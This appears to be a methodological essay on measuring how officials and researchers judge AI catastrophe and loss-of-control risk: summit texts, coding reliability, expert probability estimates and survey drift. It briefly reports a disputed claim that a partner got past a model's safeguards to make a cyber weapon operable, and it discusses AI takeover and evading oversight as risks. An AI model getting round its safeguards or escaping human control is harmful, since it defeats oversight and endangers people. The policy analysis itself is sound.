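The British government raised the subject early, promising in its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that in the most extreme and unlikely cases "humanity could lose control of AI completely". A week later he hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park.

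| Summit text | Who signed | Words on the danger or the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | "propensity to evade human oversight" |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, without the US and UK | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy" |
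| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, without the US and China | Outside testing "where appropriate" |

The wording became more specific at Seoul, where ministers also agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk. It became much blander in Paris in 2025. The Paris Call made safety the main subject again, but its signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

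Each text in the table has a different set of signatories, so the table doesn't show how the opinion of "the world" changed. Britain refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement partly because the statement did too little on national security, so the mild wording didn't reflect growing British confidence. A declaration can contain only what every signatory will accept, and one reluctant government can remove a phrase that all the others wanted.

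Diplomats and lawmakers also reuse each other's wording. The Bletchley Declaration refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and a recital in the EU's AI Act, adopted the next year, contains exactly those words. An analyst who treated the two texts as separate signs of concern would count the same wording twice, as with the definition shared by California and New York.

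In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and emphasised crime and national security. Five months later, the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Someone who tracked only the name would have wrongly concluded that the government had lost interest in loss of control, a risk that alignment research addresses.

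### Turning texts into data

Content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, fixes the rules in advance. This makes it harder for someone who already believes that governments are relaxing about AI risk to pick only the quotations that support that belief. The first step is to choose the documents before checking what they say about AI risk. An analyst might take each government's main AI strategy, law or executive order in each year, plus every joint declaration from a summit of leaders or ministers. Adding a striking essay or speech later would bias the result, because nobody looks for the speeches that left AI risk out.

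The second step is to write a codebook that defines each category and gives examples of what does and doesn't belong in it. A code for loss of control might cover any passage that describes AI acting against human direction in a way people can't readily stop. It should exclude the stock phrase "safe, reliable and controllable", which Chinese officials use about AI in all kinds of documents, because a simple search for "control" would count it as alarm. As with company frameworks, the codebook also needs separate entries for the capability at which the danger arises, how likely the text makes the danger sound, and what the text requires people to do, because each can change independently.

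Two people then code the passages without consulting each other, ideally with the names of countries and leaders removed. Suppose they read 50 passages and decide whether each one mentions loss of control:

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder: yes** | 10 | 6 |
| **First coder: no** | 4 | 30 |

They agree on 40 of the 50 passages, or 80%. Some of that agreement is luck. The first coder says yes to 32% of passages and the second to 28%, so if both had answered at random at those rates, they would have agreed on

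0.32 × 0.28 + 0.68 × 0.72 ≈ 0.58

of them. Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders got beyond chance, as a share of how far they could have got:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often want about 0.8 before they rely on a code, so the two coders should discuss their disagreements, clarify the codebook and try again on new passages. The Bletchley Declaration's "unintended issues of control" is the kind of phrase they would code differently, because it could mean an AI takeover or a chatbot that ignores its instructions.

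Kappa can be low for rare categories even when coders agree on most passages, and loss of control is rare in most government documents. If both coders had said yes to one passage, both had said no to 45, and each had said yes to two that the other rejected, they would have agreed 92% of the time. Kappa would be 0.29, because coders who say no this often would agree 89% of the time by chance. An analyst should therefore publish the full table of agreements as well as the kappa, and include enough passages that mention the danger to test the coders properly.

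### Studies of AI policy texts

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) coded 84 documents from governments, companies and other bodies. Transparency appeared in 73 of them and the avoidance of harm in 60, but no principle appeared in all 84. The study shows that coding can summarise a large and varied set of texts. However, it describes them at only one point in time, and a principle such as avoiding harm covers everything from a biased hiring tool to extinction.

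AGORA is closer to what a study of drift would need, because it keeps adding laws and orders and its editors tag each one by theme. Its entry for Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, has nine tags for risk factors and 22 for governance strategies. A second editor is supposed to review the tags, but the entry for California's law still carries a notice that this review hasn't happened, so its tags are one person's reading. The tags also record which themes appear in a text but not how seriously it treats them, so a passing reference to loss of control and a whole chapter on it could get the same tag.

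Language models can code thousands of documents at little cost, and they have done well on some tasks. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) found that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than paid online workers at sorting tweets and news articles. In *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023) tested GPT-4 on 27 coding tasks. Its accuracy varied so much between tasks that they recommend checking it against human coding every time. Today's models are far better, but changing coders partway through a study can still make the danger line appear to move when it hasn't.

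Suppose 30% of passages really mention loss of control, this year and next. The first year's model finds 70% of the real mentions and wrongly flags 5% of the other passages, so it reports a share of 24.5%. The next year the analyst switches to a better model that finds 90% of the mentions, with the same rate of false alarms. The reported share rises to 30.5%, and six points of apparent alarm have come from a software upgrade. If people have coded a random sample from each year, the analyst can correct for this:

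true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Both years then come out at 30%. The simplest precaution is to run one fixed version of one model on the documents from every year. Even then, the human sample should cover each period and language separately, because a model may be better at detecting a veiled warning in English than in Chinese. A model may also recognise a famous text such as the Bletchley Declaration and code it by its reputation rather than its wording, and removing the names won't always prevent this.

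### What officials leave out

Good coding establishes what a document contains, but officials have many reasons for their wording besides their opinion of the danger. In May 2026 the White House was preparing an order that asked AI companies for 90 days' access to new models before release. Defense One (2026) reported that the administration dropped it after industry complaints, and that the version Trump signed two weeks later asked for 30 days. Officials' opinion of the danger probably didn't change that much in two weeks. Comparing drafts with final texts gives some idea of how much bargaining affected the wording. A researcher who has only final texts will mistake some of the effects of bargaining for changes in what officials believe.

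A change of government can reverse a text overnight. Trump called Biden's reporting requirement one of his predecessor's "radical practices", but in May 2026 Loesel, writing at a think tank that dislikes both policies, observed that the Trump administration was building something remarkably similar. Coders would record a sharp loosening in January 2025 and a tightening in June 2026. Some attitudes lasted through both changes, including the preference for staying ahead, which Biden shared. In his last week in office, he signed an order that made economic competitiveness one of the aims of building AI infrastructure (Federal Register, 2025).

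Silence is the hardest thing to code because it can have several explanations. The 2026 order might omit loss of control because officials don't believe in it, because they consider it too distant, or because another document deals with it. Coders should therefore treat silence as a missing answer unless that type of document would normally cover the subject. The purpose of China's framework is to list the risks, so the removal of loss of control from a third version would be informative, while its absence from an order on network security is not.

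Secrecy affects the United States most. Trump's 2026 order set up a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold for a covered model is also classified. The framework for cooperating with companies is unclassified, but the White House withheld it. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

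The framework is known only from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." It excludes open models, which anyone can download, so an open model and a closed one with identical abilities would be on opposite sides of the government's line. The standard for "state-of-the-art" also rises as models improve, so officials could apply the same words to a far stronger model in 2027 and exempt the one that alarmed them in 2026.

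The US government has therefore replaced its public threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which measured danger badly, with a secret test that may measure one kind of danger rather well. The new threshold is closer to a danger line because it is based on what models can do. But the National Security Agency could raise or lower it at any time, and researchers coding documents outside the government would not know.

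### What governments do

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing, his administration directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

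Nobody could have predicted this from the published texts. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes it as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and the government did not publish its legal basis. The Harvard Law Review points out that in May 2025 the same administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the export control list. A coder would have recorded that decision as a loosening.

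An action like this has serious consequences, so it is better evidence of what officials will refuse than a declaration they can sign without consequence. It disrupted a product with, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of users, and Rozenshtein thought a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. But the two sides disagreed about what the government was refusing. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had declined to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find without any bypass.

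If Sacks was right, the government's line depended on safeguards, and officials could accept the model's abilities as long as ordinary users couldn't reach them. If Anthropic was right, officials had restricted one company's product for abilities they allowed in another's, and the administration's long quarrel with Anthropic may explain why. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it rested on no agreed threshold of danger, and said the motive was impossible to tell. Restricting only foreigners is an odd response to a fear of catastrophe, since a model that might escape human control would be just as dangerous in American hands. The directive therefore suggests that officials were thinking about misuse by adversaries.

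Later events partly test whether the quarrel was the real reason. If it was, the government should not have restricted other companies' models with similar abilities, and at first it reportedly had no plans to. But on June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Nolan writes that officials had found capabilities similar to those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic. That makes a line based on capability more plausible, though officials may also have wanted to avoid looking vindictive.

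Actions can also set limits on where officials' danger line lies, in a way that words can't. A model that officials knowingly allow, with the safeguards it has, sets a lower limit on their line for that kind of risk, and a model they block sets an upper limit. Anthropic's models have done both, because the government blocked them and then restored access after several weeks. The models' abilities are unlikely to have changed much in that time, so officials must have come to trust the safeguards more, revised their view of the original report, or decided that the ban did too much harm. The first two are changes in belief, and the third is a change in tolerance. Telling them apart would require the government's assessments from before and after the ban, which it has not published.

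## Comparing estimates framed in different terms

Governments rarely estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, but researchers often do. Their published estimates range from 2% to well over 50%. Almost every estimate describes a different event, so some of that range may not reflect disagreement, and ranking the researchers from calm to alarmed by their numbers could be misleading.

### Nine estimates side by side

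Three safety researchers gave personal estimates in September and October 2026. McGreevy (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic saw a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the risk at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*.

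Two groups had answered surveys earlier in the year. In February, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders of work on AI safety and other extreme risks, gave a median of 25%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a March survey of a Harvard audience for a talk on Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% band.

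| Estimate | Who gave it | Outcome | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (median) | 1,321 AI researchers in ESPAI, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No deadline | None |
| 2% (median) | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Slow AI progress up to 2030 |
| 10% (median) | The same LEAP experts | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Rapid AI progress up to 2030 |
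| 25% (median) | 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | None |
| About 50% (median) | 89 people at the Harvard talk, March 2026 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No deadline | Companies develop AI largely unimpeded |
| Over 10% | Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None, or a lack of proper safeguards (reports differ) |
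| At least 10% | Nanda, September 2026 | AI leads to human extinction | None stated | None stated |
| One in three | Turner, September 2026 | AI takeover | None stated | None stated |
| One in three | Turner, October 2026 | AI kills humanity | Ten years | None stated |

The two LEAP rows share an outcome and a deadline. All other pairs of rows differ in at least one of the last three columns, and usually in two.

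### Extinction, disempowerment and mass death

Extinction is the narrowest outcome in the table. Anyone who gives it a 10% chance must give at least 10% to "extinction or disempowerment", which includes it. Mass death and disempowerment overlap, but neither contains the other. If AI took permanent control but left everyone alive, that would count only for ESPAI. An engineered pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity but left the survivors in charge would count only for LEAP. So even if the surveys were otherwise identical, ESPAI's 5% and LEAP's 10% wouldn't show which respondents were more worried.

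People also disagree about what disempowerment is. One of the 59 safety leaders put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if humans as they exist today were gone. A third wondered how much control most people have over their own lives now.

EconoTimes notes that Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three in his September essay, without specifying a period, and in October gave the same odds of AI killing humanity within ten years. The October claim is much stronger, because a takeover need not kill everyone and could come after 2036. If one takeover in four ended in extinction, a one-in-three chance of takeover would imply only an 8% chance of extinction. Turner was probably expressing the same rough sense of danger both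 times, since he called the October figure an intuitive judgement rather than the result of a formal model, though he may have become far more pessimistic in under six weeks.

"Catastrophic harm" can be an even looser term. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports results from MIT and the University of Queensland in which experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030. LEAP's median expert gave only a 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, even with rapid progress. But LEAP's experts also gave a 62% chance of a much smaller disaster by 2050, killing 50 people or causing $100 billion of damage. In the same survey wave, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives about 16%, which is close to 21.5%. The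 two groups may hold similar views and differ mainly in how many deaths they call catastrophic.

### Any cause, AI, or loss of control

The safety leaders' question did not mention AI. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. LEAP's median expert attributed 67% of the risk of global catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Multiplying the safety leaders' 25% by those shares gives estimates of about 17% and 8% for the risk from AI. People who work on AI safety probably attribute more of the danger to AI than LEAP's experts do, so even 17% may be too low.

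The Forecasting Research Institute announced that the median expert in its 2022 forecasting tournament (XPT) saw a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100. Readers can also mistake this figure for an estimate of AI risk, but it covers all causes, including nuclear war and pandemics. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI was 3%.

ESPAI's respondents gave loss of control a higher probability than AI catastrophes in general, even though loss of control is one of those catastrophes. An analyst converting an estimate from one framing to another therefore can't assume that people's answers are logically consistent.

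### From ten years to 2100

Hubinger's figure covers ten years and the safety leaders' covers about 74. To convert one period into the other, an analyst has to assume something about when the danger comes. Suppose the risk is the same every year for as long as humanity survives. A 10% risk over ten years leaves a 90% chance of getting through each decade, and 2100 is about 7.4 decades away, so the risk by then is

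1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 0.54

or 54%. But many people expect the transition to very capable AI to be the dangerous part. If humanity gets through it, the yearly risk should fall, and the result then depends on how fast:

| Yearly risk, given 10% over the first ten years | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 54% |
| Halves every ten years | 19% |
| Halves every five years | 13% |
| Halves every two years | Just over 10% |

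Four people could therefore agree exactly about the next decade and give answers for 2100 that differ by a factor of five.

Assumptions about when the danger comes can reverse the ranking of two estimates. At a constant rate, the safety leaders' 25% before 2100 works out at 3.8% per decade, well below Hubinger's figure. If nearly all of the danger comes in the next ten years, their estimate for this decade is close to 25%, well above his. The safety leaders' median date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence was 2033, so they probably expect much of the danger early, which a constant rate would not reflect.

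For rapid progress, the median forecasts of LEAP's experts are 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, which imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and half that afterwards. Someone who put the risk over the next ten years at 10%, and assumed the yearly risk would halve after 2050 in the same way, would get about 41% by 2100. That is a better-informed guess than 54%, but it relies on the timing implied by experts who think the coming decade is far safer than Hubinger does.

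### Conditions that readers drop

Kestin and Soares took their question from ESPAI but told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". To remove that condition, an analyst needs two more numbers from each person. Suppose someone at the Harvard talk put the risk at 50% if nobody intervenes and at 10% if governments do, and gave a 60% chance that nobody would. Her unconditional estimate would be

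0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34

or 34%. Someone who was sure governments would act could have given the same 50% and have an unconditional estimate of 10%.

Journalists sometimes omit the condition attached to an estimate. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported that Hubinger considered current risks low and that his 10% applied "without proper safeguards". McGreevy gave the figure without that condition. If Hubinger did mean the 10% to be conditional, and thought there was a 50% chance of safeguards that would remove nearly all of the risk, his overall estimate would be about 5%. The word "could" is also ambiguous, since a 10% chance that AI will be able to kill everyone is much less alarming than a 10% chance that it will do so.

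### Medians, means and odds

ESPAI's 5% is a median. The mean answer to the same question was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Among the safety leaders, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The safety leaders' median was five times the researchers', but their mean was only about twice as high. Both ratios are valid, but the median describes a typical member of each group, while the mean also reflects how high the most worried members' answers were.

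When people answer in odds, the average depends on which numbers are averaged. If one person says 1 in 10 and another says 1 in a million, the mean of their probabilities is about 5%, but averaging the 10 and the million gives roughly 1 in 500,000. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, warns that averages of very widely scattered forecasts may never converge, however many people answer. The mean of probabilities avoids this problem because probabilities can't exceed 100%, but the second number in "1 in a million" has no upper limit, so its average may not converge.

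### Who was asked

Even identical wording doesn't make surveys comparable if the respondents differ. Kestin and Soares also asked their audience whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, using the exact words of a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Before the talk, 93% agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 YouGov poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Rising concern can't explain these differences, because the students answered later than the voters and agreed much less. People who attend a talk about extinction are unusual, as are people who lead organisations that try to prevent it.

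Knowledge of safety research may account for some of the differences between groups. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("p(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe). The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts. About 63% knew little or nothing of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Respondents fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. When asked how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6.

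Field concludes that advocates should begin by explaining the concepts, which assumes that knowledge produces concern. Concern could equally lead to knowledge, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The sample can't settle this. About one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

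In the Harvard survey, people who had read a lot about the danger gave much the same estimates before the talk as people who had read little, so familiarity was not associated with concern among those who had chosen to come. The talk had the most effect on newcomers. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The whole audience's mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and its median moved up one band, to between 60% and 80%.

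Soares, who gave the talk, is also a co-author of the study, and some people may have raised their answers because they felt he expected it. Either way, about an hour of discussion moved the median by a full band. A survey taken after a frightening week of news could show a similar rise, and its respondents might have returned to their earlier views by the following month.

### How the format changes the answer

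Karger and colleagues, who ran the 2022 tournament, also tested how question format affects the public's estimates. They showed some people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 1 in 15 million, compared with 5% among people who answered in the usual way. That gap is far larger than any disagreement between experts and superforecasters.

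The new format changed two things at once, so nobody knows which one lowered people's estimates. The examples of rare events may have reminded people how small a probability can be, or writing "1 in" may have brought lotteries to mind. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested testing the two separately, by showing some people rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and others ordinary events written as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die. If only the first group's estimates fell sharply, the examples of rare events would be the cause.

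Experts may be less easily swayed by the format. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, argued that most of the tournament's experts had already formed considered views and that superforecasters are used to probabilities. A sceptic answered that the effect could still be large. If the format lowered experts' answers by a factor of a thousand instead of a million, 5% would become 1 in 20,000.

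Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, replies that the effect has appeared only once and that nobody has shown the tiny estimates to be more reliable than the ordinary ones. She also argues that anyone who thinks about AI risk for long will come across other rare events, so if such comparisons had a lasting effect, people who had thought most about the subject should give the lowest numbers, which they did not do in ESPAI. This is a good argument against the idea that 5% is a mistake people would correct after a moment's thought. It is weaker against the possibility that people have only a vague sense of the danger, and that the number they give always depends partly on the question's format. Repeating the experiment on AI researchers would be cheap, and until someone does so, the level of ESPAI's median deserves less trust than its stability.

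Answer bands can also steer people. Kestin and Soares offered seven bands, five of them above 20%. A researcher who held ESPAI's median view would have been on the boundary between the lowest two and might have wondered whether she was being complacent. Someone who put the risk at one in a million would have had to choose the same band as someone who put it at 4%.

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. They did not ask for probabilities because they think asking for predictions hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Only 3% of the answers concerned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

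The survey's critics and defenders give different response rates, but both are correct because they count different people. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which covers everyone who started the survey. Grace's 4% matches the 4,260 people whose answers they analysed, out of nearly 100,000 invited.

The 3% is compatible with ESPAI, where more than half of the respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, because a researcher can believe that extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Another 4% of answers in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues fell into a separate category for alignment and control, and some of those may have come from people who fear a takeover. The question recorded only each person's greatest worry, so O'Donovan and colleagues go too far when they read the results as evidence that researchers see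 AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and someone in that majority could still name jobs as their main worry.

Some experts avoid numbers. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who identified the superforecasters, says in Harvard Kennedy School's *how should policymakers use forecasting* that a phrase such as "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%. "Meaningful" probably covers an even wider range, because many people would call a 1% risk of extinction meaningful. Personal percentages may not be much more precise.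 Scribner reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, gave 10% to 20% in August 2026 and said that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". When several people say 10%, they may mean little more than "far too high". Nanda called his own figure "ridiculously high", which suggests a risk tolerance well below 10%.

### Comparisons that need no conversion

An estimate for a narrow event sets a minimum for any broader event that includes it. If Nanda gives extinction from AI at least 10%, he must, to be consistent, give at least 10% to extinction or disempowerment from AI, which is what ESPAI asks about. He is therefore more worried than the median researcher was in 2023, and this comparison requires no assumption about timing. Turner's October figure similarly implies at least one in three on the safety leaders' question, because killing humanity within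 ten years would mean extinction before 2100. That is above the leaders' median of 25%.

The inference works only from a narrower outcome to a broader one. The safety leaders' 25% sets no minimum for extinction within ten years, since they might have been thinking of disempowerment in 2080. Conditional estimates can't be used this way either, so Hubinger can be compared with ESPAI's researchers only if his 10% did not depend on a lack of safeguards. The minimums also assume consistent answers, which survey respondents often don't give. Still, an analyst who has only published figures can learn more from a few such comparisons than from a long list of adjusted percentages.

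### Could everything go on one scale?

Company frameworks define thresholds by ability and laws define them by computation, so comparing them with surveys would require a scale that covers all three. The strongest argument for such a scale uses capability as the common measure. Training computation is a rough guide to capability, models' test results show roughly how capable an AI must be to meet a company's threshold, and LEAP has attached probabilities of catastrophe to two levels of progress. In principle, an analyst could convert a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations into the capability that much computation produces this year, then find the risk that experts associate with that capability.

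| Step in the conversion | Evidence available | What the analyst must assume |
|---|---|---|
| From computation to capability | Trends in how much computation a given capability takes | All developers gain efficiency at the same rate, and models gain little from extra computation when they answer |
| From a company's threshold to the same capability scale | Tests of models that met or nearly met the threshold | One number can describe abilities as different as weapons biology and AI research |
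| From capability to probability | LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios | The curve between the two points has a known shape, and safeguards stay the same |
| From probability to danger line | The survey of national security specialists' risk tolerance | The people who estimated the risk share those specialists' tolerance and have the same catastrophe in mind |

The third step alone introduces a large error. Suppose the slow scenario is at 0 on a capability scale and the rapid one is at 1, with risks of 2% and 10% by 2100. A person who tolerates a 5% risk has her danger line at 0.38 if risk rises in a straight line between the scenarios, or at 0.57 if it rises by a constant percentage with each equal increase in capability. An AI halfway between the scenarios would therefore be too dangerous for her under the straight-line assumption but acceptable under the other. No survey has covered a system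 in between.

The conversion from computation to capability also goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. The table would need a new column every year, and estimates of the yearly gain vary so widely that even a new column would be uncertain by a factor of 20.

A deeper objection is that the thresholds mark different kinds of judgement. Compute thresholds and some company thresholds are early warnings set well below the danger line. An analyst who entered Anthropic's automated research threshold in the table as the level the company finds unacceptable would make Anthropic look far more cautious than it is.

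A single panel is the most promising place to build a modest version of the scale. LEAP's members already forecast dates for artificial general intelligence and how long a task AI will be able to complete, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's account of wave 8. LEAP could ask them how likely a catastrophe would be within ten years if AI could complete a week's work unaided, and then a year's, with today's safeguards in both cases. It could also ask how much risk each of them would accept. The risk curve and the tolerance would then come from the same people, so nobody would need to combine answers from different groups. A company's threshold could be added to the scale if the company published how long a task its model could complete when it reached that threshold. Compute thresholds would still need a new conversion each year.

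### When to compare only directions

Without such a panel, comparing the direction in which each source's estimate has moved is usually safer than converting the estimates to a common format. Suppose one survey's estimate falls from 5% to 4%, while another's, given as odds, falls from 1 in 15 million to 1 in 20 million. The levels can't be reconciled, but readers can tell that both groups have become less worried without knowing why the formats differ. The comparison requires only that each survey kept the same wording and recruitment method, and that its estimate moved by more than chance would explain.

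Estimates with different deadlines can also show whether views moved in the same direction, if the deadlines stay fixed and the rounds are close together. If Hubinger said 5% next year for another ten-year period and the safety leaders' median fell to 15%, both would have moved down, whether the danger came early or late. The sizes of the changes could not be compared, because a five-point fall in a ten-year estimate could correspond to a fall of anywhere from five to more than twenty points in an estimate for 2100.

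Even the direction of a change can mislead. Estimates of headline risk, for example, can rise while the danger line also rises. An analyst should therefore first decide whether an increase in each source's estimate would mean a higher or lower danger line, and leave out any source where it could mean either.

For some purposes, it is not enough to know whether estimates have risen or fallen. In the two-state model of a race to superintelligence, a mutual pause required both governments' estimates to be at least about 10%. Two governments could both grow more worried and still be on opposite sides of that figure. To find out whether both had reached it, someone would have to ask officials in both countries the same question, with the same outcome, period and condition.

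## Telling a change of belief from a change in the measure

Suppose officials put the risk from highly capable AI at 10% in 2026 and 6% in 2028, in response to an identically worded question. They may have become less worried, or they may have begun to use percentages differently or to picture a different kind of AI. The most worried officials may also have stopped answering.

### Real change, recalibration and redefinition

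Researchers who study organisations met this problem when they tried to measure the effects of training. A leadership course may improve how managers lead, but it may also change what they mean by leadership. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager (1976) therefore distinguished alpha, beta and gamma change. *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change* (Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein, 1984) quotes their definitions.

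Alpha change is a real change of opinion, with the scale and the concept staying the same. For example, a researcher might lower her estimate for AI that automates AI research from 12% to 8% because she has seen monitoring catch misbehaving models.

Beta change occurs when a respondent recalibrates the scale. An official who writes 10% for any danger he takes seriously might attend a forecasting course, learn how often events with a 10% chance happen, and write 2% the next year for the same degree of worry. Verbal scales are probably even more vulnerable. After two years of alarming news, a person may describe as "somewhat concerned" a level of worry she would once have called "very concerned".

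Gamma change is a change in what a concept means to respondents. Asked about "highly capable AI" in 2023, many people would have thought of GPT-4, but in 2026 the phrase suggests agents that work alone for hours. The meaning of such a phrase can change even while a survey is open. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the length of software task that the best measured AI could reliably complete rose from 1.5 to 3.1 hours during the three weeks of LEAP's wave 8. Two panellists who answered a question about "today's best AI" at opposite ends of that period could have had very different systems in mind.

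Redefinition can also hide a real change. Suppose that in 2023 a researcher took "highly capable AI" to mean a system she considered 4% likely to cause catastrophe. By 2026 she takes the term to mean a much stronger system, which she would have given a 12% chance of causing catastrophe in 2023 but now gives 4%. She answers 4% both times, although her estimate for the stronger system has fallen by two-thirds.

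Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980), in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, infer real change only after ruling out recalibration and redefinition. Most published comparisons of AI risk estimates do not rule out either.

### Changes in who answers

A group's average can fall without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 30% of a survey's respondents work on AI safety and put the risk at 25% on average, while everyone else averages 5%. If safety researchers make up only 10% of the next round, the mean falls from 11% to 7%:

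- Before: 0.30 × 25% + 0.70 × 5% = 11%
- After: 0.10 × 25% + 0.90 × 5% = 7%

An analyst who knows what the shares should be can correct for this by weighting. Counting each remaining safety researcher three times, and everyone else 0.78 times, brings the mean back to 11%. Murphy and colleagues used a version called raking, which adjusts the weights to match several characteristics at once, including age, continent and ties to effective altruism. But weighting assumes that the people who left resembled the members of their group who stayed. If the most worried safety researchers left and the rest average 20%, the weighted mean is 9.5%, which still shows a fall that didn't happen.

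Drop-out is rarely random. When Zhang and colleagues wrote to the 2016 respondents again in 2019, 29% of those who did not reply had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 14% of those who did. The difference was not significant once they considered all the respondents' characteristics together, but researchers educated in Asia have tended to give shorter timelines, so losing them could have made the group look more sceptical about AI. NIMLAS's *Attrition Research Review* (2026), from the University of Michigan, warns that drop-out can also change the relationships between answers. If people who expect both early AI and catastrophe are the most likely to leave, the link between short timelines and high risk will appear to weaken.

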